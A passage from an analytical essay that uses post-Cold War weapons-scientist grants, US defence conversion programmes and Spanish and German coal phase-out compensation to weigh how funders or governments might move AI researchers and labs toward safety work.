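The gap Ball reported between grant-holders and other scientists could have arisen even if the grants changed nobody's mind. A scientist with friends at a German university would have found it easier to win a Western grant, and would also have had less reason to consider going to North Korea. Suppose that half of the scientists have such contacts and that 8 percent of them would consider going, compared with 29 percent of the rest. Suppose also that 80 percent of those with contacts win grants and 20 percent of the others do. Then 12 percent of grant-holders and 25 percent of everyone else would consider going, which matches the gap Ball reported.

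A better comparison would be between grant-holders and rejected applicants, since both groups wanted Western money and knew how to apply for it. But there were only about 70 rejected applicants, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. Ball did report that scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. This makes it less likely that the gap merely reflects a general ability to win grants, but it doesn't rule out foreign contacts as an explanation.

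Grant-holders also had a motive to give the answers the survey's funder wanted. The US State Department paid for the survey, through its ISTC programme, to evaluate its support for Russian science. A scientist who hoped for another grant might have hesitated to admit an interest in Iran, even though the interviewers promised confidentiality.

Far fewer scientists went than said they would consider it. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. A willing scientist still needs an offer and a way to leave, and many who consider an offer will turn it down. The survey could also understate the danger, because a scientist can sell knowledge without leaving home.

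The value of the grants depends on how many willing scientists would actually go. If grants caused the whole drop from 25 to 12 percent, which is a generous assumption, and one in 100 willing scientists would go, it would take about 770 grants to stop one person. At the ISTC's average payment of about $2,000 a year, that would cost roughly $1.5 million a year, which could still be a bargain if the person knew how to make a bomb. If only one in 10,000 would go, the cost would be about $150 million a year. The survey gives no way to choose between these rates.

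The two studies together do not prove that grants kept scientists out of Iran, because a physicist who gave up research could have taken a harmless job instead. Ganguli's evidence on cause and effect is much stronger than the survey's, but the outcome she measured matters less to a government worried about weapons.

### Unpaid physicists and well-paid AI researchers

The Soros grants paid people to continue work they already wanted to do, whereas capabilities researchers would have to give up such work to accept an offer to move to safety. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a grant that keeps a safety researcher from leaving the field for lack of funds. Ganguli's results are more encouraging for grants of that kind than for drawing people out of frontier labs.

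The difference in income is an even bigger obstacle. In 1993 the average Russian wage was about $26 a month. In 1996 staff at the nuclear weapons centre Chelyabinsk-70 had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Soros could offer thousands of scientists a year's salary for $14 million. If AI staff earn $500,000 a year before shares, the same offer to Anthropic's 5,300 employees alone would cost $2.65 billion and would not replace any of their shares.

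A larger budget would not fully solve this, because the Soros grants worked by reaching people who had nowhere else to go. A capabilities researcher who turns down a grant keeps a well-paid job, and one who accepts can usually go back to it. Moscow's scientists are a closer comparison than those in the provinces, but even they were poor next to capabilities researchers. The senior researchers whose departure would slow a lab most resemble the Soviet team leaders, who had good options and whose choice to stay in science did not depend on the grant.

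Some people in AI do have weaker alternatives. A doctoral student whose funding is about to run out, or an academic who cannot afford enough computing power, might stay in safety research if offered a modest fellowship. A funder could test this cheaply by scoring applicants, funding those above a fixed cutoff and tracking the careers of people on both sides of it. Capabilities researchers might also become easier to move into safety research if investment collapsed and labs began to lay off staff, since a year's pay is worth much more to someone who has just lost a job.

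## What happened to defence firms and workers after the Cold War

While Western governments were paying weapons scientists in Moscow and Kyiv, the United States was shrinking its own arms industry. In 1993 President Bill Clinton promised to help defence companies and their staff move into civilian work, and his government had far more money for this than Russia's did. Unlike the science centres, the American programmes dealt with whole firms, which had shareholders, unions and influence in Washington.

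Powers and Markusen (1999) report in *A Just Transition?* that Congress and two presidents cut the inflation-adjusted military budget by about a third after 1987, and spending on new weapons by nearly 70 percent. Private-sector jobs that depended on defence fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996.

The country as a whole could absorb job losses on this scale. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *After the Cold War* (1992), up to 2.5 million defence jobs, including those of soldiers, might disappear in ten years, or about 0.2 percent of American jobs each year. After the Second World War, 12.4 million people had left the defence industries by 1948 with little difficulty. Consumers had wartime savings to spend, and the government had agreed with contractors in advance how it would end their contracts. It also made partial payments of up to 90 percent of their claims.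 The cuts of the 1990s hurt most in a few places, such as Los Angeles and the area around New London, Connecticut, where up to one worker in five had a defence job.

### What counts as conversion

People use the word *conversion* for three changes. A plant can switch from military to civilian products and keep its workers and machines. A firm can diversify by starting or buying a civilian business. Workers can also take their skills to civilian employers.

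A defence firm can diversify without making fewer weapons. Suppose a firm sells weapons worth 60 and civilian goods worth 40, then buys a civilian company with sales of 50. Its defence share drops from 60 to 40 percent, but it makes as many weapons as before. Von Boemcken (2017), in *Defence conversion*, would not call this conversion, because conversion requires military production to shrink and the freed resources to go to civilian use. A weapons plant that closes and dismisses its staff meets only the first condition. By the same standard, a frontier lab that hired a large safety team and kept its capabilities teams intact would have diversified without converting.

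### The Technology Reinvestment Project

Clinton's conversion programme spent about $16.5 billion from 1993 to 1997, but little of it moved anyone from military to civilian work. Greg Bischak, an economist who supported conversion, broke down the total for Foreign Policy In Focus. About $6.8 billion went to defence technology, $4.8 billion to new high-tech industries, $3.4 billion to people leaving the armed forces and $1.4 billion to defence workers and their communities. He judged that only 12 percent of the defence technology money had any real conversion benefit.

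The centrepiece was the Technology Reinvestment Project. Companies proposed technologies with both military and civilian uses, and a Pentagon research agency chose which to fund. Clinton presented it as a way to replace defence jobs with skilled civilian ones. According to Powers and Markusen, many officials privately expected defence contractors to fail in commercial markets and mainly wanted them to learn cheaper production methods from commercial partners. A local union president recalled the officials' message as "this isn't about jobs". Unions lobbied for two rules that would have favoured companies that kept or added jobs, but neither became law.

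More than 80 percent of the projects the programme had funded by 1996 had a strong defence focus, yet critics in Congress complained that it was not military enough. Its annual funding fell from $472 million in 1993 to $85 million in 1997, and the programme that replaced it only adapted commercial technology for military use. The Pentagon controlled money meant to move firms away from weapons and used most of it to get better weapons. A fund for AI safety could similarly end up paying for capabilities work if its managers worked for an agency that mainly wanted more capable systems.

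### Paying contractors to merge

In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, reportedly hinted to defence executives at a dinner that they should reduce capacity, preferably by merging or selling divisions. The industry came to call the dinner the Last Supper. The Pentagon then agreed to reimburse some of the costs of merging, such as severance pay, because it expected the merged firms to make weapons more cheaply. Critics called the reimbursements "payoffs for layoffs".

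Estimates of the cost to taxpayers differ by a factor of ten. GAO reported that the Pentagon had reimbursed $179 million by September 1996. The Pentagon expected to pay $775 million for five of the mergers, about a tenth of it for severance pay and services for workers. Bischak's estimate was $1.8 billion, which may include claims the Pentagon had not yet paid.

The Pentagon got much less in return than it had hoped. GAO concluded that savings had reached only 15 to 25 percent of what the firms had promised, and the firms did not have to prove that they had saved anything. Some of the mergers would probably have happened without the money, because investors wanted companies to specialise and executives had ambitions of their own.

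The number of large contractors that accounted for two-thirds of the Pentagon's purchases of defence products fell from 17 to 8. But Powers and Markusen found little evidence that the mergers had closed production lines or reduced capacity. A government that paid AI labs to merge could likewise end up with fewer owners and as much computing power as before. This might still be useful if rivalry between the labs was the main danger, but it would not move anyone into safety research.

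### How Hughes Electronics became a civilian company

Hughes Electronics, based in Los Angeles, was among the most successful of the large contractors at diversifying. It developed commercial products such as home satellite dishes. Defence fell from 75 percent of its business in 1990 to 40 percent in 1995, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Its total revenue grew faster than inflation, so its civilian revenue rose to more than 2.4 times its 1990 level. But Hughes also laid off more than 14,000 workers.

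Hughes later sold its defence division to Raytheon, another large contractor. The Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group, reported that Raytheon planned more than 2,000 layoffs in the county. Powers and Markusen put its total projected job cuts at 15,000. The owners of Hughes had moved into civilian business, while their former defence staff either made weapons for Raytheon or had to look for work.

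Getting an existing plant to make something new was harder. HR Textron of Burbank, California, worked with the machinists' union to adapt its servo-mechanisms, which control movement, for commercial aircraft. Productivity in the pilot division rose by 20 percent, and the company began adding jobs again. But the managers who supported the project moved to another site, and their replacements preferred traditional methods. Union officials also found it hard to be the company's partners while negotiating contracts with it, and the partnership collapsed.

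Defence firms often failed when they tried to move into civilian markets. Bergstrom, in *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia*, cites a 1990 government report in which defence contractors considered about 85 percent of conversion projects "doomed to failure". A study for General Dynamics, a maker of submarines and other weapons, found that 80 percent of contractors' acquisitions of civilian companies were unprofitable.

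### Why defence skills sold badly

Defence firms had learned to compete on engineering more than on cost. If a contractor spent 130 on a weapon it had priced at 100, the government might cover much of the difference, and it often paid for research whether or not it succeeded. A company that made the same mistake with a television would lose 30 on each one. Contractors also tended to add expensive features that few private customers would pay for, a habit critics called gold-plating.

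Defence firms' knowledge of marketing was just as specialised. A firm with one buyer needs to understand that buyer's rules and plans but has no reason to learn what airlines or households want. So conversion programmes had to teach managers about commercial markets and help them do basic market research.

Secrecy made things worse, since engineers could not show a new employer their classified work and firms could not advertise what they had built. Even workers whose work was not classified had trouble explaining what they could do. In Connecticut, a programme for people laid off from the Electric Boat submarine shipyard helped them describe their skills in terms outside employers would understand. Some then qualified for the building trades, and others took short courses in computer-controlled machining or fibre-optic installation.

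Frontier labs would have an easier time with costs and marketing because they already sell to businesses and the public. But their researchers could face a version of the secrecy problem if their best work is a training method they may not discuss outside the lab. A funder that wanted to hire them would need another way to judge their skills, such as a paid trial project.

### What laid-off workers lost

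The Los Angeles region lost 127,000 jobs in defence-related industries between 1988 and 1994, according to *Post Cold War Frontiers* (Oden, Markusen and colleagues, 1996). Powers and Markusen put this at 45 percent of the region's aerospace jobs. Los Angeles specialised in Cold War weapons, so it suffered badly when the Pentagon stopped ordering them. Its contractors had not planned what else their plants could make and doubted they could succeed in commercial markets. Film, clothing and business services were growing, but Oden and colleagues thought these industries would not replace the well-paid manufacturing jobs.

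Laid-off engineers had trouble finding new work. A study by Paul Ong of UCLA found that 41 percent of them were out of work for at least 27 weeks, as were 42 percent of workers over 55 (Los Angeles Times, *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry*). Thomas and Ong's *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (2002) found that engineers who did get new jobs earned less than before.

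These figures show that aerospace workers suffered, but not whether they suffered more than other people who lost their jobs in the same recession. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* (1996) compared California's aerospace workers with workers in similar industries. Two of its researchers, Schoeni and Dardia, reported in *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers* (1998) that aerospace workers did not fare appreciably differently from workers who made other durable goods, such as cars and machinery. They therefore questioned whether the government should give defence workers special help. The finding doesn't mean that aerospace workers did well, since workers in both groups could lose a great deal.

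Displaced workers' losses were large. Schoeni and Dardia (1997), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, estimated that Californians who lost their jobs in the downsizings of the early 1990s earned 17 to 25 percent less in the long run. They used administrative records of 833,004 workers in many industries, and individual losses varied widely. Powers and Markusen report typical pay cuts of 20 to 40 percent for defence workers who found new jobs. Their evidence is weaker because there was no national sample of these workers, so they combined local surveys with interviews. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that even skilled workers who found new jobs often took large and lasting pay cuts.

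### Retraining that was too short

The federal government set aside $159 million from 1993 to 1997 to retrain private-sector defence workers, or about $114 for each of the 1.4 million lost jobs. It spent more than 20 times as much on people leaving the armed forces. Defence workers could also use the general programme for displaced workers, whose budget was much larger.

In the 1995 financial year, 72 percent of the people who completed the general programme found work. Their average wage was $10.70 an hour some months later, compared with $11.80 in the jobs they had lost. Defence workers did about as well as everyone else in the programme. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the training helped, because nobody compared the participants with similar people who had not taken it.

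The programme suited people who needed help with job applications better than it suited missile engineers. Courses typically lasted nine to twelve weeks, and advisers often gave people standard lists of growing occupations without asking what they already knew. Basic unemployment benefit ended after 26 weeks, so few people could afford a course longer than that. The Economic Roundtable recommended 6 to 18 months of training for Los Angeles aerospace workers who wanted jobs at their old skill level. It found that only one or two percent of laid-off workers were getting any retraining and that almost no courses lasted more than three months.

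Some companies trained workers before laying them off. The Labor Department gave nine local projects between $400,000 and $1 million each to combine such training with plans for new products. In Indiana, AM General and the car workers' union improved production of a civilian version of the Humvee, a military vehicle, and avoided 400 planned layoffs. Training before a layoff might suit AI better than retraining after one, because a researcher could learn evaluation or interpretability while keeping a salary and access to the lab's models.

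### Russian factories with few customers

Russia had to convert a much larger defence industry with far fewer resources. Estimates of the Soviet industry's workforce range from 6.5 million to 14 million. The state owned the factories, supplied their materials and covered their expenses, so the factories had no capital of their own to invest in new products. Many also ran clinics and other services for their towns. Russian officials estimated that conversion would cost $150 billion, about twice the country's economic output in 1992.

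Earle and Komarov, in *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry*, used a 1994 survey of 439 industrial firms to measure conversion, which they distinguished from demilitarisation, meaning any fall in military output. Because prices were unreliable, they measured output mainly by the number of workers producing it. Military production at defence firms had fallen by about 25 percent since 1990, while civilian production at the same firms had hardly changed. The most heavily military firms had cut weapons work by 40 to 50 percent, and growth in their civilian work had made up for only a fifth to a third of the cut.

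Most of the workers had therefore left without moving to civilian production in the same firm. Other industrial firms were shrinking too, so few could have found similar work there. The survey did not cover services. Some defence engineers may have started successful businesses, but Earle and Komarov found no evidence that many had.

Lack of experience with civilian goods explains part of the failure, but the bigger problem in the 1990s was that few Russians could afford to buy what the defence plants made. By 1998 the country's civilian production had fallen to 37 percent of its 1991 level, according to Bergstrom. The plants did have some experience with civilian products, which had made up 20 to 40 percent of their output in the Soviet era, although they had kept this work almost entirely separate from weapons.

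Many Russian defence plants waited for the state to start buying weapons again. In 2009, after two decades of decline, the industry still employed 2.5 to 3 million people, and President Vladimir Putin later planned to spend $700 billion on arms by 2020. Bergstrom sees much of this spending as aid for the plants and their blue-collar workers, the kind of voters Putin depends on.

### A missile designer and a cola maker

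Separately from its grants to weapons scientists, the United States tried to convert some of these plants. In 1994 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $16.9 million for four model projects that paired Russian defence enterprises with American companies. It matched Mashinostroyenia, a famous designer of missiles and space rockets, with the Double Cola Company of Tennessee to turn one of Mashinostroyenia's buildings into a bottling plant. Other bidders proposed projects that used rocket technology, but the Pentagon took the lowest bid, as it usually did. The Russians found the idea insulting, the partners could not agree, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract after spending $195,000.

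Another of the four partnerships later became a successful hearing-aid company. A third adapted military technology for air traffic control but employed at most 60 Russian defence workers. The partners in the fourth refurbished dental chairs until their money ran out.

The Pentagon then moved its conversion money into an investment fund, which did worse. Auditors found that the fund had spent $32.6 million of its $66.7 million on management, including fees at a Moscow country club. Congress had already barred new conversion projects, partly because critics thought the United States was subsidising Russia at the expense of its own defence workers.

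Most commentators considered the effort a failure by the early 2000s, which Bergstrom thinks was too harsh. Several projects that were struggling then later recovered. Of 34 conversion projects across the former Soviet Union, 12 (35 percent) were at least initially successful. Bergstrom compares this with the 15 percent of American projects that contractors thought might succeed. The comparison is weak, because the American figure is based on opinion and the other counts initial successes. The effort cost about $88 million for nearly 4,000 jobs, or a fairly low $22,000 each. The Energy Department's programme for weapons scientists had spent about five times as much per reported job. But 4,000 jobs could make almost no difference to an industry that employed millions.

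### Who gained from the American cuts

Sales at nine large American contractors fell by 5.7 percent between 1989 and 1997, while employment fell by more than 11 percent. Their shareholders often did well. Powers and Markusen show that an index of aerospace and defence shares returned 19 percent a year over that period, including dividends, compared with 16 percent for the S&P 500 index of large companies. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $402 in defence shares and $328 in the S&P 500.

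At General Dynamics, shareholders did well while the workforce shrank. The company's sales fell by 67 percent and its workforce by 72 percent, partly because it sold divisions, and defence still made up 90 percent of its business. Yet its shares returned 29 percent a year. Northrop Grumman, which cut its workforce by about a quarter, returned 31 percent a year, but Boeing returned only 14 percent, less than the wider market. Part of the gains may also have been a recovery from low share prices, if investors at the end of 1989 expected deeper cuts than the firms went on to suffer.

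Workers rarely received anything comparable. They gained from the higher share prices only if they owned shares, and merger payments for severance and job services were small. A skilled machinist could lose a third of his pay in a restructuring that made the company's owners richer.

The owners' gains did not give them a stake in civilian conversion either, because shares in a merged arms company are worth more when the government buys more arms.

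### What happened to the lobbying

Defence companies resisted deep cuts before the mergers began. According to Powers and Markusen, business leaders, senior Pentagon officials, members of Congress and some unions successfully lobbied against a larger reduction. By the end of 1993, the government had agreed to keep a substantial military industry and try to save money by making it more efficient.

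It is much less clear whether the merged firms then lobbied more or less. A good test would compare each firm's lobbying before and after its merger with that of firms that did not merge, but Powers and Markusen offer no such comparison. Mergers might be expected to increase lobbying, because fewer, larger contractors have more to gain from each budget decision and can cooperate more easily. Congress was pushing for higher defence spending from 1995, but this does not prove that the merged firms were responsible. The payments did not require any company to stop lobbying, so there is little reason to think that they had that effect.

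The companies also turned to foreign buyers. World arms sales fell by more than half between 1985 and 1995, but the American share grew from about a quarter to about half, so American exports stayed roughly level. The government helped by spending $7.8 billion on promoting foreign arms sales in 1996 and 1997. Many buyers insisted on making part of the weapons themselves, so exports protected company profits better than American jobs. AI labs might respond similarly to a limit at home by moving work or sales to countries without one.

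In the early 1990s, several unions that had usually fought the cancellation of weapons contracts joined peace groups in asking the government to spend the savings from defence cuts on civilian projects. Their members were already losing jobs, so they had less reason to defend the old budget. Parts of this alliance broke down once it became clear that most of the savings would go to reducing the deficit.

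### Redirection when demand is growing

The Pentagon, the main buyer of weapons, cut its orders, which gave defence firms and workers a reason to change before anyone offered them help. Even so, most large contractors found it easier to merge, shrink or export than to make civilian goods. A frontier lab has many customers whose demand for capable AI is growing, so a similar offer of help would probably persuade fewer of its owners to move into safety.

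Many defence suppliers also could still return to their old work. Vernez, Dardia and colleagues (1996), in *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors*, studied 25 small firms in southern California. Few had used federal conversion programmes. Most had cut staff, but their managers believed they could return to peak production within a few months. When military spending rose again after the attacks of September 2001, the defence industry was still there to meet the demand. An AI lab that slowed down but kept its chips and staff could return to its earlier pace at least as quickly.

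Powers and Markusen argue that the American programmes paid for new technology without creating enough customers for it. In earlier decades the government had done both. It carried mail by air in the 1920s, which helped commercial aviation grow, and the Pentagon was an early buyer of semiconductors and computers. A government that wanted more safety work from labs could likewise require independent testing of powerful models or buy it under long contracts. Those contracts would attract new suppliers as well as existing labs, but they would not by themselves reduce the demand for more capable models.

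## What compensation did to votes and closures in coal regions

Coal is a closer match for AI than the arms industry in one respect: a government that wants to end coal has to close mines and power stations that still have customers, whereas the Pentagon could shrink the arms industry by ordering fewer weapons. Spain and Germany have both paid for such closures, and researchers have measured how nearby voters reacted.

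### Payments to workers, regions and owners

Unions and many governments describe their aim as a *just transition*. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) traces the idea to the labour movement. It means that people who depend on a declining industry get a secure and dignified route to other work, and that their unions and employers help negotiate the terms. A government that closed a mine without consulting anyone and only paid the miners would not meet this definition, however much it paid.

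Redundancy pay, early pensions and retraining help the people who lose their jobs. Regional funds pay for new businesses, roads or land restoration, so they can also help a shopkeeper whose customers were miners. Payments to owners replace lost profits and may persuade a company not to sue, but they give local voters little reason to support the closure.

### Spain's agreement with the coal unions

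Spanish coal mining had been shrinking since the late 1980s and survived on subsidies. In 2010 the European Union ruled that Spain could keep paying them only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. A Socialist government took office in June 2018 and negotiated for six weeks with unions, mining companies and the governments of the mining regions. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019.

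The government promised €250 million in support and investment between 2019 and 2027. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors were due to lose their jobs. Those over 48 or with 25 years' service could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for every year worked, and retraining for green industries. Their municipalities would get money for new businesses and environmental restoration. The total comes to about €149,000 per lost job, although some of it was for people who had never worked in a mine.

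The agreement became law in January 2019, and Spain held a general election that April. Bolet and colleagues compared 108 coal-mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much the vote changed in each group instead of its level. They estimated that the Socialist vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the coal municipalities than in the others, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.1 points.

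This is a small gain, but the party had just agreed to close the area's best-known industry. Bolet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved jobs abroad. If the Socialists would have lost as much by closing the mines without an agreement, the agreement gained them about 3.4 points. That figure is speculative, because the study has no example of a closure without an agreement.

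### What the Spanish comparison assumes

The method assumes that without the agreement, the Socialist vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups of municipalities. Nobody can observe that directly, but the gap between the groups stayed steady through the four elections from 2008 to 2016. The gain was also larger close to the mines, shrinking by about 0.05 points for every 10 kilometres away from them. Results were similar when Bolet and colleagues used all of Spain for comparison.

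The estimate also assumes that nothing besides the agreement changed votes specifically in the coal municipalities between 2016 and 2019. The Socialists campaigned on a wider "Green New Deal", and local newspapers in coal regions covered the transition about five times as much as national ones. Some voters may have liked the attention as much as the terms of the agreement. The estimate therefore measures the combined effect of everything that came with the agreement, including the payments, negotiations and publicity.

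Direct payments to miners do not seem to explain the result on their own, because the Socialist gain was no larger where miners made up more of the population. The gain was about 1.7 points larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. The unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. However, other differences between Asturias and the other two provinces in 2019 could also have produced the larger gain.

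The payments may still have mattered indirectly. Union and business negotiators said in interviews that the protections for individual miners helped win their support. Generous terms for fewer than 2,000 workers could have won over the unions, which then persuaded many more voters. This suggests that an offer to AI staff might gain more support if they trusted the people who negotiated it, though few AI researchers belong to a union that could negotiate for them.

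### What coal regions want from compensation

Surveys help separate the kinds of payment that Spain combined. For *Creating Climate Coalitions*, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) surveyed people in the United States and India. Their American samples included 3,702 people from the general public and 516 from coal regions. Their Indian samples included 2,102 people from the general public and 1,556 from coal districts, 850 of them miners. They also surveyed people in places that both depend on fossil fuels and face physical danger from climate change.

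Respondents read about a climate policy that would raise energy bills and cost some fossil fuel workers their jobs. They then divided the revenue between those workers, protection from climate damage, green energy and equal rebates for everyone. Gaikwad and colleagues varied the cost, using $16, $64 or $256 a month per household in the United States, but the amount made little difference to most answers. They also asked whether payments should go to individuals or whole communities, and whether governments should avoid policies that threaten the identity of coal communities.

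| | US coal regions | US public | Indian coal regions | Indian public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue given to fossil fuel workers | 35% | 22% | 32% | 26% |
| Prefer paying communities (people from fossil fuel households) | 52% | 37% | 56% | 54% |
| Oppose policies that threaten coal communities' identity | 72% | 57% | 74% | 61% |

People in coal regions wanted more money for workers than the general public did, but the public was also willing to give workers a substantial share. About half of the people in American coal regions whose households relied on fossil fuel jobs preferred that the money go to the whole community. In written answers, 32 percent of respondents from these regions mentioned families, schools, local shops or similar community themes, compared with 4 percent of the general public. A payment that replaced only miners' wages would leave out much of what people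 there feared losing.

These answers show how people would spend the money once a policy existed, not whether compensation would make them support it. A separate American survey came closer to testing that. Gaikwad and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the four uses and asked whether they would pay $64 a month for it. Green energy won the most support, followed by rebates and then payments to workers. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that adding money for retraining raised support for climate policy in West Virginia, Wyoming, Kentucky, Louisiana and Alaska, but not in Texas.

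A smaller survey covered 248 people in Appalachia, an American coal region, and 1,001 people nationally. The Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Fossil Fuel communities support climate policy coupled with just transition assistance* reports that both groups backed help for workers, such as pension funding and pay for lost income, and that the coal communities supported climate policy if it came with such help.

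Support for climate policies in surveys can shrink once people see the cost. *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal* (2019) found that each extra €10 a year on household bills reduced support for a phase-out by about seven percentage points. *Climate at what cost?* (2026) notes that surveys typically find strong support for climate policies, but other evidence suggests that people are sensitive to losses.

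### German voters after the closures

German voters reacted less favourably than Spanish ones. *Asymmetric backlash against structural economic change* (Stutzmann 2025) studied closures of coal mines and power stations between 2007 and 2022. The affected groups received compensation, and unions and businesses took part in the decisions, so the closures met the usual conditions for avoiding a backlash. The Social Democrats, the party most closely associated with the issue, still lost votes, and turnout fell.

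The estimates in Stutzmann's appendix to the article cover 21 municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia, a western state with a long history of coal mining. In state elections after a closure, the Social Democratic vote fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to 371 other municipalities, and by 1.0 point relative to 134 with more similar populations and economies. Abstention rose by 1.5 and 1.3 points in the same comparisons. The far-right AfD did not gain measurably.

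Timing may explain part of the contrast with Spain. Spaniards voted three months after the agreement became law, before most of the money and many of the agreement's effects had arrived, while Germans voted after a local mine or power station had closed. The Spanish Socialists could also present themselves as rescuing regions whose mines were already failing, whereas many German voters may have expected the Social Democrats to protect coal.

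In Stutzmann's study, 13 of the 21 places had their first closure before the 2017 state election, so the results do not show how Germany's later national coal deal worked. But more recent evidence is also discouraging. *Agencies of transition* (Kleinheisterkamp-González, 2025) examines why German coal workers do not accept the energy transition despite strong unions, a formal say in company decisions and negotiated benefits.

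Voters can react more strongly where coal jobs disappear without a national agreement. In the United States, *Backlash to fossil fuel phase-outs* (2022) estimates that coal-mining job losses raised the Republican vote by about 4 points in 2012 and 3.2 points in 2016. Compensation might have softened that reaction, but a comparison with Europe can't show this because American and European voters differ in too many ways.

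### Germany's coal commission and the money it released

In June 2018, the German government appointed a commission to settle the future of coal. Its members came from industry, unions, environmental groups, research and the coal regions. In January 2019 they proposed ending coal power by 2038, and parliament passed a law based on their proposal in 2020.

*Overcoming political stalemates* (2023), which draws on 18 interviews with commission members, credits the commission with breaking a deadlock, but finds that the end date was too late for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and that the coal regions received large sums. *Late and expensive*, whose title expresses a similar judgement, reports that support for workers and regions became the commission's main objective, backed by unions, industry, state governments and parties that feared a surge in far-right populism.

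The largest payments went to regions:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions | €40 billion | Investment in new industry and transport |
| Coal workers | €5 billion | Retirement at 58 without deductions |
| RWE | €2.6 billion | Early closure of lignite plants in the west |
| LEAG | Up to €1.75 billion | Early closure of lignite plants in the east |

*Germany bids farewell to coal*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the leaders of three eastern German states won much of the money for coal regions and a slower phase-out. Early retirement spares older workers the kind of retraining that served American defence workers poorly, but it may be an expensive way to help them. According to a study described in PIK's *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024), subsidising moves to new jobs would be more effective.

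Germany negotiated compensation with the owners of lignite plants, which burn a soft, low-grade coal, and offered payments to the owners of hard-coal plants through yearly auctions from 2020 to 2026. Hard-coal plants that did not win an auction would have to close without payment between 2027 and 2038.

Lignite holds too little energy to be worth transporting far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine, and closing one disrupts the plans for the other. RWE and LEAG also owned 90 percent of Germany's lignite capacity between them, which left little room for competition. Hard-coal plants can burn coal shipped from as far away as Australia, so Germany could close them one at a time.

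### How a closure auction sets a price

Suppose a government wants to close three of five equal power stations, each with a different owner. The owners would lose €10 million, €30 million, €60 million, €100 million and €150 million by closing. Each owner submits a sealed bid, and the government accepts the three lowest.

The government could pay every winner the lowest losing bid. If all five owners bid what they would lose by closing, the price is 100 and the three closures cost 300. No winner can raise the price by asking for more, because a loser's bid sets it. An owner who exaggerates only risks missing a profitable deal, so each owner does best by bidding their true loss.

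Alternatively, the government could pay each winner its own bid. This would cost only 100 in total if owners bid honestly, but they would no longer have a reason to. The owner who would lose 10 might ask for 90 if it guessed that others would bid up to 100. Under either rule, competition limits the price. If the government needed all five plants to close, no bid would lose, and each owner could demand as much as the government was willing to pay.

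The threat of closure without payment also lowers the price an owner will accept to close early. A plant that would earn 10 a year for ten years is worth 100 to its owner, ignoring interest. If the law will close it after four years anyway, the owner gives up only 40 by closing now. Part of the saving in an auction like Germany's therefore comes from the law that would otherwise close plants without payment.

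Auctions risk paying for closures that would have happened anyway (the additionality problem), because the owners with the least to lose bid lowest. The plant worth 10 in the example may have been about to close after one more year. If so, a government that pays the lowest losing bid spends 100, an accurate market price, only to bring that closure forward by a year.

### Whether RWE's plants would have closed anyway

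European Union law restricts government subsidies to companies, so Germany needed the European Commission's approval for its payments to RWE and LEAG. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in March 2021. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes the Commission's doubts about how Germany had calculated the companies' lost profits. Germany had assumed that the plants would run for another 48 to 70 years without the coal phase-out law, and had used price forecasts from 2018, before the cost of carbon permits rose sharply.

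Environmental groups and smaller energy companies argued that many of the plants would soon have closed even without payment. Thirteen of RWE's 16 installations had opened in the 1960s or 1970s. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, pointed out that coal plants worldwide have closed at an average age of 46. It calculated that, by that standard, the deal brought forward the closure of only three of RWE's 15 units and seven of LEAG's 11. Other objectors expected rising carbon prices to make lignite unprofitable.

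RWE replied that its lignite plants would be among the last to leave the market, because it had already paid for the plants and mines and running them was cheap. The company put its total loss at €8.7 billion, more than three times the payment, and said it would have challenged a closure without compensation in court.

Events supported RWE's argument, at least for the next few years. Average German electricity prices rose from about €30 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235 in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Old lignite plants could earn a lot at those prices, despite the higher cost of carbon permits. Germany also asked RWE to keep two old units running for 15 months longer to save gas.

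Germany then submitted a narrower calculation that covered only units closing by March 2025 and their lost profits until the end of 2026. It used market prices for future electricity and carbon permits. In today's money, eight of these units would lose about €2.2 billion, while the payments to RWE, made in instalments, would be worth about €1.7 billion. The calculation also allowed for the rise in electricity prices that the closures would cause, the same effect that made compensation cheap in the model of free carbon permits.

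But the sum had very little to do with this calculation. Germany had agreed to pay €2.6 billion before the energy crisis, and the amount stayed the same when the closure dates, the prices and the method all changed. In 2022, RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. Germany argued that extra revenue from the two delayed units would help make up for the earlier closures. RWE may also have stopped expecting much profit from lignite in the 2030s.

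Without a closure law, the units that closed in 2021 and 2022 would probably have kept running through the energy crisis, but it is much less certain that the newer units would have run until 2038. The European Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023.

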